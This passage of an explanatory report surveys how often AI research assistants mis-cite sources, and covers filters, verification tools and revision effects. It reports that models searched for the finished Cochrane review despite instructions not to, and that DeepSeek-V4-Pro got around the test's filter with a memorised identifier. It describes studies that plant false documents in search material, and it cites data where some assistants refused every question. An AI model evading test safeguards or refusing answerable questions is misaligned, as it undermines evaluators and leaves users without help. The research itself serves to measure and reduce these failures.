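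Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found similarly low accuracy in August 2025, with 40% to 80% of citations accurate, depending on the system. They tested systems from the GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 generation, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

Amani and colleagues examined where each claim in an answer could have come from. They split the answers into single claims and looked for support first in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and then in pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. The citation right after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages the answer didn't cite. About 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages.

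A claim supported only by an uncited page is still less likely to be false than one with no support. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited page did, and 2.84 when nothing did. The judges were small, older models, and a different one judged each company's answers, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the four platforms.

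The four studies measured different things:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenBioRQ* | A real paper that gives the claim no support | 11–16% |
| Amani and colleagues | A claim with no support in any page the search returned | 15–20% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A citation that doesn't support its statement | 20–60% |
| *Cited but Not Verified* (commercial models) | A claim whose facts the cited page contradicts, lacks or leaves uncertain | 23–61% |

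The first two rows describe the more serious failures. About 8% of the claims that human-written medical papers attribute to a source contain major errors, according to Baethge and Jergas, so the models in *OpenBioRQ* did somewhat worse than people. The comparison is rough because people judged the papers, while a language model judged the models' claims. The lower two rows include claims that are partly right or go slightly beyond the source. Publishers who want every cited fact to appear on the cited page should expect failure rates in that range unless they add further checks.

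None of these studies covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models rarely fabricate citations, but a model can copy identifiers from its search results without understanding the sources, so the cited sources may not support its claims.

### Conclusions compared with Cochrane reviews

A report can cite every source correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues tested this with Cochrane's medical reviews in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). They turned the aims of 268 reviews into questions and had eight models and research agents answer each with a paragraph. All the reviews came out after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them.

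In the main version of the test, a filter removed Cochrane's own pages and anything published after the review, so the models had to work from the underlying studies. The filter was necessary because the models searched for the finished review even when told not to. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by using an identifier it had memorised to request a review from another database.

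A language model then split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. It labelled each fact as supported, contradicted or not supported, where the last label means that the review neither backs the fact nor conflicts with it. The score for correctness is:

precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

If the review supports ten of an answer's 20 facts and contradicts two, the answer's precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

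The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.34 with the filter and 0.51 without it. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models with the filter on 185 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.41, but the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The two sets of reviews differ, so part of the increase from 0.34 to 0.41 could come from easier questions.

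Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, and nearly all contained at least one that the review did not support. These figures make the systems seem less accurate than they are, because the answers were long. GPT-5.1's answers, for example, had about 53 facts each. If each of 50 facts independently had a 3% chance of contradicting the review, 78% of answers would contain at least one contradiction.

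A fact missing from the review isn't necessarily wrong. A Cochrane review answers a narrow question and often includes only certain kinds of study, so an answer may correctly mention a side effect or a trial the review doesn't cover. The automatic judge also had only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it could miss facts in the full text.

This second problem seems fairly small. Doctors labelled 129 facts from the answers with the full review open, and found that it supported 54, contradicted 19 and did not support 56. The automatic judge gave the same label in 83% of the cases used to test it, even though it had only the summaries. So most of the "not supported" facts were probably absent from the whole review. Nobody checked whether they were true, so they can't be counted as errors or as correct.

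The contradictions are better evidence of error, although they aren't conclusive either. Two doctors labelled the facts independently and agreed on only 69% of them, and a third settled the rest. The 19 contradictions make up 15% of the sample, but the sample comes from just 13 answers, so the true share could be quite different.

There is also no human score to compare with. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95, but this shows only that copied conclusions score highly. A second team of experts reviewing the same evidence would use different words and emphasise different results, so their conclusions would presumably score lower.

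Jung and colleagues read the records of 20 answers and found that the model had made mistakes when combining the evidence in 18 of them, and had searched badly or chosen poor sources in six. Some answers presented evidence as firm when the review had called it very uncertain, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources the model had retrieved. Other common errors were reversing the effect of a treatment and drawing conclusions that were too broad.

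The filter makes the test harder than ordinary use, in which an assistant can find the Cochrane review and summarise it. Without the filter, 56% of answers from Google's AI Overviews and 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, still contradicted the review at least once. People who need a Cochrane review's conclusion are better off reading its plain-language summary, which is free and short. For questions that no review has covered yet, the results with the filter are the better guide to error rates.

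### What a hallucination rate of 4% means

Some of the most widely reported error rates come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. It measures what models know without searching, so it doesn't directly measure errors in research reports. But it shows what a model tends to do when it lacks evidence, and a model also lacks evidence when a search finds nothing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions with short answers in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

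hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. This can be very different from the share among all questions. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The model must have answered about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

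Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not released when the results came out, has the lowest rate. Voss reports that it "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but that is also a percentage of the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss places it among models that answered at least 45% correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

The table compares these models with two from the original test. The percentage of all questions answered wrongly and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 were calculated from the published scores.

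| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4.2% |

Fable 5.2 gets far fewer questions wrong than GPT-5 did, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rate has improved much less, because the number of questions the model can't answer has also fallen.

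A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining most of them. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives a penalty of nine points for a 90% confidence threshold. With that penalty, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24. Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if its instructions stated the higher penalty, but the test doesn't include such instructions.

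## Making the assistant leave out or qualify what it cannot support

Developers can lower an assistant's error rate by keeping its writing close to the sources, deleting or softening doubtful claims, or training the model to decline when it lacks evidence. Each method has a drawback, usually the loss of correct information that the reader would have wanted. None of them helps much when the source itself is false.

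### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

In a system of several agents, a developer first needs to know which agent makes the mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues start from each sentence in the final report that its citations fail to support. They compare it with the material its author, one of the agents, was working from, and look for four faults:

- The material doesn't support the sentence, so the agent made up at least part of it.
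- The material supports the sentence, but only in passages that have no citation.
- The material had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- The agent kept some citations but left out others that the sentence needs.

If they find no fault, they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the material, and keep going back until they find a fault or reach the original web page. The results are approximate because a language model does the labeling, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences.

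They applied this method to three open-source assistants, using 20 research questions:

| Assistant | Claims supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the other errors were citation mistakes. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal note numbers instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

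The method makes the orchestrator, which assembles the final report, look worse than it is, because the search for a fault starts there and stops at the first one found. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the orchestrator's fault. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Only 4% of snippets copied from a single page had faults. In general, agents that handled one document at a time were much more reliable than those that combined several.

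Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the copied snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. With each change, the share of supported claims rose from about 65% to about 70%, while an overall quality score barely changed. But each percentage has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. With the snippets, the share of citations that support their claims also rose from 88% to 94%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement. Even if both gains are real, about 30% of claims would still lack adequate support.

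Zhan and colleagues found that in Gemini's and OpenAI's assistants, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the research. However, only 0.2% to 1.8% of the assistants' planned steps depended on an earlier invented claim. Checking the notes before the next round of searches would therefore prevent some errors, but probably not most.

### More searching and stricter demands for citations

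More research doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* tested two models with a limit on the number of tool calls, such as web searches, they could make. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts in a claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
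| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Average accuracy fell by more than half, from 79% to 37%. The study describes this as a drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The models evidently found suitable pages but cited them for claims the pages didn't support.

The study's explanation, that too much information overloads the models, is plausible. But the study applies each citation to every uncited sentence before it, which may exaggerate the effect because longer passages have more chances to fail. The samples also seem small. All of Claude's percentages are consistent with fewer than 50 claims per limit, so the size of its decline is uncertain, though GPT-5.4's decline is too steep to be chance.

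Limiting an assistant to two searches would be a poor solution because the assistant would miss a lot of evidence, including evidence against its conclusions. The study scored only the claims that reports made, so its scores don't reflect these omissions.

Demanding more citations can also backfire. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, examined 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often produced unsupported claims about concepts.

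Hirsch and colleagues instructed the model not to use uncited information, which a model can obey by writing less. Developers should probably prefer this kind of instruction to one that requires a citation for every statement, because a model can satisfy that by inventing references. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, though.

### Filtering claims with a guarantee

An instruction doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. A statistical method called conformal prediction can, under certain conditions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to delete doubtful claims from a model's text. The method has four steps:

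1. Split each report into claims and give each claim a score for how likely it is to be right.
2. Have people label the claims in n reports, called the calibration set. For each report, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims.
3. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest, and choose the one at the position given by the formula below.
4. In every new report, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

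position = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable share of reports that still contain an unsupported claim. With 99 calibration reports and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th value, because 100 × 0.9 = 90.

This works because, if the new report is of the same kind as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to land in any position when all 100 cut-offs are sorted from least to most strict. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the working cut-off is strict enough to remove all the new report's unsupported claims.

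The filter also removes supported claims. Suppose a calibration report has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the one at 0.70 is unsupported. Removing it requires a cut-off just above 0.70, which also removes the two supported claims below it. With a better scoring method, the unsupported claim would score lowest and the filter could remove it alone.

Stricter targets require more labelled calibration reports, because α can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). The 2% chance of an error suggested earlier for critical claims in a policy report requires at least 49 calibration reports, and the 1% suggested for a clinical guideline requires at least 99. With only the minimum number of reports, the working cut-off is the strictest one that any of them needed.

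Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, which answered from memory. They scored each claim by having the model answer the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim. On biographies, the filter removed about half of the claims, and the share of answers with no false claims rose from less than a third to about 80%. It cut a paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to little more than his years of birth and death, nationality and home region. The filter removed a smaller share of claims where GPT-4 was already more accurate. On questions from Google searches, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points.

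The filter can remove much more of an answer when a model has to search in several steps. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to two small, older models on three sets of 60 questions. With a 95% target, 96% to 97% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 4% to 31% of claims were kept, and in the worst case about 90% of answers were empty.

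The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds because an empty answer, which contains nothing unsupported, counts as a success. In the worst case, at least 2.8% of all answers still had an unsupported claim, and only 9.7% of answers had any text left. At least 29% of those therefore contained an unsupported claim, which is within the range for unfiltered answers.

The poor result is probably due to the score, which measured how closely a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim. A page on insomnia therapy resembles "19 minutes sooner" and "29 minutes sooner" about equally. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes, about a related method, that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable score. Anyone who uses such a filter should therefore report how many answers are empty and how often the rest contain errors.

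### When new reports differ from the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that new reports and the calibration set are like random draws from the same pool. A new model, a new subject or harder questions can break this assumption, and no one could tell from the filter's output that this had happened.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a test in which the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the new claims from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods were less affected, but they kept much less of the correct content.

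Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into a calibration half and a test half. The share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because the test halves were small. A team with one small calibration set could be unlucky and do noticeably worse than its target.

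### Flagging doubtful citations

Goo and colleagues use the same arithmetic to catch bad citations without deleting anything. They collect citations known to be unsupported, have a verifier score each one, and sort the scores. The formula then gives a cut-off that should catch at least 90% of unsupported citations. When a citation scores at or below the cut-off, the program looks for a better source among the passages already retrieved and has the verifier check the match. If it finds none, it marks the sentence as unverified and leaves it for a person to review.

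This guarantee is weaker for the reader of a whole report. If a report has ten unsupported citations and the filter independently catches each with 90% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

The amount of checking depends heavily on which kind of bad citation is used to set the cut-off. Goo and colleagues first set it using an easy kind, in which the passage came from the wrong part of the right paper. They then tried that cut-off on 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

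| Citations used to set the cut-off | Hard errors caught | Citations flagged in real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 37% | 3% to 6% |
| Hard errors | 90% | about 46% |

In a report with 200 citations, a person would have to check about 7 to 12 with the first cut-off and about 92 with the second. Real errors probably fall between the two kinds in difficulty, but people most need help with the hard ones, and catching those means checking nearly half the citations.

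Goo and colleagues recommend resetting the cut-off for each system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. This sample would omit the errors that the verifier missed, which tend to be the hard ones. A random sample of all citations is safer but requires more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 50 of them takes about 1,000 labels.

### Wording that matches the evidence

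An assistant can often make a doubtful claim safe by making it less specific instead of deleting it, an option that Mohri and Hashimoto's theory includes. If a source supports "fell asleep 19 minutes sooner", it also supports "fell asleep sooner", which would still be true if the right figure were 15 minutes. But the reader loses the size of the effect, which may be what they wanted to know.

Removing detail can also make a claim stronger. "Adults with chronic insomnia fell asleep sooner" is less specific than the original finding but still accurate, whereas "adults fell asleep sooner" covers people the trial never studied. A filter that scores each claim separately can cause the same problem if it gives "the trial excluded people over 65" a low score and deletes it. The remaining claims then seem to apply to everyone, even though each could still pass a check against its source.

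Stating the evidence in the sentence is safer than hedging with "may" or "probably". A phrase such as "one trial of 412 adults found" shows readers how much support the claim has, and a verifier can check it against the source. Hedges depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence, and misplaced ones can lead readers to reject correct claims.

Some evidence suggests that telling an assistant to qualify its claims helps. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents in the material that DeerFlow, an open-source assistant, could search. They told it to look for independent support for important claims and to qualify or omit those with weak, outdated or conflicting evidence. With this instruction, 37% to 57% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model, compared with 60% to 76% without it. The instruction combined checking with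 careful wording, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed.

### Training a model to decline

Training can make a model more willing to leave a claim out if a wrong answer earns less reward than "I don't know", as in the confidence-target rule by Kalai and colleagues. But a model can also learn to decline too often.

Zhan and colleagues' results illustrate excessive caution, although the researchers compared finished products and didn't test how training affected them. They gave each of six assistants 25 questions that had an answer and 25 that they had altered to have none. Each assistant had two attempts at every question and needed to get only one right.

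| Assistant | Correct when an answer existed | Correctly reported no answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Salesforce's assistant has the best overall score but didn't answer any question correctly. A program that always replied "no answer" would score 50%, higher than all six assistants. If developers trained a model to maximise this score, it could learn to refuse every question. Under the rule by Kalai and colleagues, a model that always refused would score zero.

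A fixed level of caution will also suit only some documents, so it helps if the user can set the model's confidence target, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A developer who uses such training should measure how many correct claims it removes as well as how many wrong ones.

### When the source is false

A claim that accurately repeats a false statement from a source will pass any test of whether the source supports it, and it may score very high because the two match so closely.

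Zhu and colleagues measured how easily this happens. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and had a model write documents that supported it. The documents looked like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers added them to the material that two open-source assistants could search, and ran each assistant with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or rebutted it.

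Without the false documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. These figures measure how often an assistant accepts a planted false document, not how often it would encounter one on the web.

Documents that looked like papers were the most persuasive (61%) and social media posts the least (38%). Timing mattered even more: 41% of reports endorsed the document's conclusion when it appeared before the research began, compared with 86% when it appeared just before the assistant wrote the report. A late source leaves no time for further searches that might contradict it, so an assistant should check any source it adds at the end before using it.

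The models could recognise these documents as false. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged misleading, and three of those models also powered the assistants. A model can therefore reject a document when its only task is to check that document, and still accept it during a long research task.

Gemini's own research tool had the same weakness. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as files. The tool endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when given one file and in 54% when given three. It was much better at discounting weak sources and endorsed only 8% of the conclusions from low-authority institutions.

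Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent check DeerFlow's finished report claim by claim, which reduced the failure rate to between 20% and 58%. Combining this check with the instruction to verify gave failure rates of 15% to 62%, and for one model the combination worked worse than either method alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

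*DRNOISE* (2026) helps explain why assistants accept such documents. The model must combine several records to answer each of the paper's 100 questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. When the researchers added one document that stated a wrong answer outright, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 89% to 1%.

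GPT-5.4 found at least one of the true records in every run. But when the false document was present, it made fewer searches, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of the records it needed much less often. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. So it could usually work out the right answer from the full set of records, but tended to stop searching once it found an easy answer.

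A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers only from 12 to 28 out of 100. An instruction that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67. The researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote that instruction, so it might help less against other kinds of false sources.

In these tests, the assistants made errors partly because they stopped searching too soon, while in *Cited but Not Verified* assistants became less accurate as they searched more. A limit on the number of searches therefore can't solve both problems. It would make more sense for the assistant to use its searches to trace critical claims back to the original data, and to write only about sources it has read closely.

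## Checking a report before it is used and correcting it afterwards

Filters and training still leave errors in a report, so someone has to check it before anyone relies on it. Software can do the simplest checks at little expense, which frees people to read the sources behind the most important claims.

### Seven checks in order

The quickest checks should come first because they can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a cited paper doesn't exist, the checker doesn't need to look for a supporting passage in it.

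| Check | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | Search databases and the web | Confirm that an apparent fake really is one |
| 2. Do its details match? | Compare title, authors, journal, year and DOI with the official record | Judge spelling variants and preprints that later appeared in a journal |
| 3. Which passage bears on the claim? | Find likely passages; confirm that a quotation appears word for word | Confirm that the passage is about the same thing |
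| 4. Is the claim as strong as the passage? | Flag suspicious wording | Decide |
| 5. Are the numbers right? | Compare figures and redo the arithmetic | Confirm that each figure describes the right group and outcome |
| 6. Is the source sound? | Look up retractions | Judge the method, and whether later work contradicts it |
| 7. What is missing? | Suggest gaps | Compare the report with a fresh search or knowledge of the field |

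Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s journalists did the first check by hand. The journalists tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the archive of the cited journal. The archive is the best evidence because the journal's own contents page should list a genuine paper even if a database doesn't.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* offers urlhealth, a free program that tries each web address and looks for dead ones in the Wayback Machine. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked only automated programs, so an unclassified link is usually genuine.

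The fifth check needs to compare what each number refers to, as well as its digits. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) cites an audit of papers written by AI agents, in which most of the unsupported numbers were real results from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only looks for "19 minutes" somewhere in the source would pass a sentence that attributes the 19 minutes to the wrong group.

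### Tools that look up references

Several tools automate the first two checks. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one that looks for each reference among those it has already verified, then reads pages from a Google search, and checks Google Scholar and publishers' records only if the reference is still in doubt.

CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, uses similar stages but can also return the verdict "potential". It gives this verdict to references that software can't settle, such as one that has "Kate" where the record has "Katherine", and leaves them for a person to judge.

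| Tool | Fabricated or wrong references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |
| GPT-5.2, same test | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |
| GPTZero, same test | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| CiteTracer | 929 of 957 (97%), with the other 28 marked "potential" | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%), or 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it read them from PDFs |

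The false-alarm rates depend heavily on the references in the test. Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial test resembles real reference lists, but GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in it and nearly half of those in the real one. The genuine references used to test CiteTracer were unusually complete database entries, and about a third came from DBLP, a computer-science database that the tool also keeps in its memory. CiteTracer would therefore probably raise more false alarms on an ordinary reference list. Anyone choosing a tool should try it on their own references first.

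Veracity, the tool behind *Nature*'s estimate, ranks whole publications instead of single references. Its maker, Grounded AI, had two AI models write 20,000 papers to learn which citation errors AI makes most often. Of the 100 publications Veracity ranked as most suspicious, 65 had invalid references, 22 had only genuine references and 13 remained unclear. Some of the unclear ones cited regional journals in languages other than English. The journalists checked only those 100 publications by hand, so nobody knows what share of all the publications with invalid references Veracity found.

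These tools don't test whether a paper supports the claim that cites it. They also differ in what they count as a fake citation. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such tools in *HALLMARK* and found that the ranking depends on whether citing a real paper with the wrong details counts as fake.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a publisher screens 100,000 references, of which 50 are fabricated. A tool that catches 95% of fakes finds about 48 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,950 genuine references, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 5% of its roughly 1,050 flags are right, even though the tool classifies about 99% of all references correctly.

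The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is how common fakes are. The table assumes that the tool catches 95% of fakes. The second and third rows use the base rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central and SSRN in August 2025, and the last row uses the rate in the literature reviews that GPT-4o wrote.

| Fakes per 100,000 references | Flags that are right, if the tool wrongly flags 1% | Flags that are right, if it wrongly flags 5.2% |
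|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1% |
| 270 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,910 | 65% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 96% | 82% |

After screening, ICLR rejected 647 papers for fabricated references, and Li and colleagues later collected 807 such references from them. If all 807 were among GPTZero's 9,000 flags, about one flag in 11 was correct. The share of correct flags may be higher, because the organisers didn't need to confirm every flag in a paper they had already decided to reject.

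A second stage can remove most false alarms before a person looks at them. In the example with 50 fakes, suppose a slower program rechecks the 1,050 flagged references, keeps 98% of the fakes and wrongly keeps 5% of the genuine ones. That leaves about 97 flags, of which nearly half are fakes. A person could check these in eight hours at five minutes each, compared with 87 for the original list.

The second program has to use different evidence from the first, or it will repeat the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that letting a model search databases can increase false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of genuine references when working from memory and 43% when it could search, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it. Models also tend to wrongly flag papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41% for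 papers published in 2021–2023 and 76% for those published in 2024–2025.

Kim and colleagues did better with a program that applies fixed rules and passes only uncertain references to a model. It caught 99% of fake references and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine ones. They treat this result as a best case because they developed the program alongside the test. Even at these rates, if 2% of references were fake, only about a third of the flagged references would be fake.

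False alarms matter much less to someone checking a single report of their own than to a publisher, who may act on one and wrongly accuse an author of fabrication. A tool that wrongly flags 5.2% of genuine references raises about five false alarms in a list of 100, which take less than half an hour to clear up.

### Checking whether claims go too far

Bad citations and exaggerated claims are more common than invented papers, so flags for the first two problems are more likely to be right. However, different verifiers often flag different claims.

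Nguyen and Bagci tested two checks in ScientistCrew, a system of 30 AI agents that writes papers from the results of a study. One agent compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper, and another compares each claim with the study's evidence. The researchers replaced five citations with papers that didn't support the citing sentence and broadened six claims beyond what the evidence supported. The two agents together found all the planted errors in each of three runs. They raised two false alarms on the unchanged claims and none on the unchanged citations.

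This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A checker that catches only 55% of bad citations would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. Running the test three times on the same errors shows that the agents are consistent, but not how they would do on other errors.

Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618 and one citation that only partly supported its sentence. The most common error, which they found five times, was a claim broader than the data supported. For example, one paper said that wrong labels in the training data reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind. ScientistCrew's checker had passed such sentences because it matched each one to a narrower claim that the data supported.

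Nguyen and Bagci therefore had the checker first write down what the study had not tested, and then judge the sentences. It caught four of the five exaggerated claims, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable sentences. They designed the rule after seeing these errors, so it may help less with other errors.

A person can use the same method. Before judging the sentence "online therapy helps adults fall asleep sooner", the checker could list what the insomnia trial left out: adults without chronic insomnia, effects after eight weeks, and comparisons with other treatments. The checker could then see that the sentence looks too broad.

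### Finding what is missing

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how well AI reviewers find errors, including omissions. Litvak put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. Litvak then gave the papers to seven general models, most of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, and to two commercial review tools.

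The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second check should use a different model.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and all excluded data, along with details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. Nothing left in the text was false, so a reviewer had to know what such a paper should contain to notice the omission.

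A research report that leaves out a contrary trial is probably harder still to check, since the reviewer has to search beyond the report to find the trial. A checklist helps with the more predictable gaps. Reviewers could use it to check whether the report includes the date of the search, the number of studies found and which of them disagree.

The test didn't measure how many of the systems' complaints were wrong. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments in total. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. The model costs about 30 cents per paper, which is trivial compared with the time someone needs to read 51 comments.

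### Checking again after a revision

Editing a report that has passed its checks can introduce new errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five AI research assistants to revise their own reports. The assistants made more than 90% of the requested changes on average, but they weakened or dropped 16% to 28% of the points covered in their first drafts.

The citations also got worse. The table shows the share of cited claims supported by their sources, averaged over three sets of questions. It leaves out the fifth assistant, which was not trained to cite sources.

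| Assistant | First draft | After "reflect and revise" | After a request about content | After a request about format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research (o4-mini) | 69% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 74% | 13% | 55% | 41% |
| LangChain's Open Deep Research | 76% | 71% | 70% | 73% |
| DR Tulu | 69% | 65% | 64% | 67% |

The formatting requests were for changes such as bullet points or a short summary, which should not have affected the evidence. More detailed instructions and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem. Companies have since replaced the models these assistants ran on, and newer ones may revise more reliably, but a check done before a revision still does not cover the text that the revision changed.

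A program that marks the differences between two drafts makes the second check much shorter. Someone should recheck every sentence that changed and every claim whose citation moved or disappeared. It is safer still to ask the assistant only for the replacement sentence and paste it into the checked draft by hand.

People also introduce errors in revision. The journal Disability Studies Quarterly retracted an article in 2026 after finding six citations that appeared to be AI hallucinations. All six were added after the first round of peer review. The author confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to strengthen the citations.

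### Deciding which claims to check

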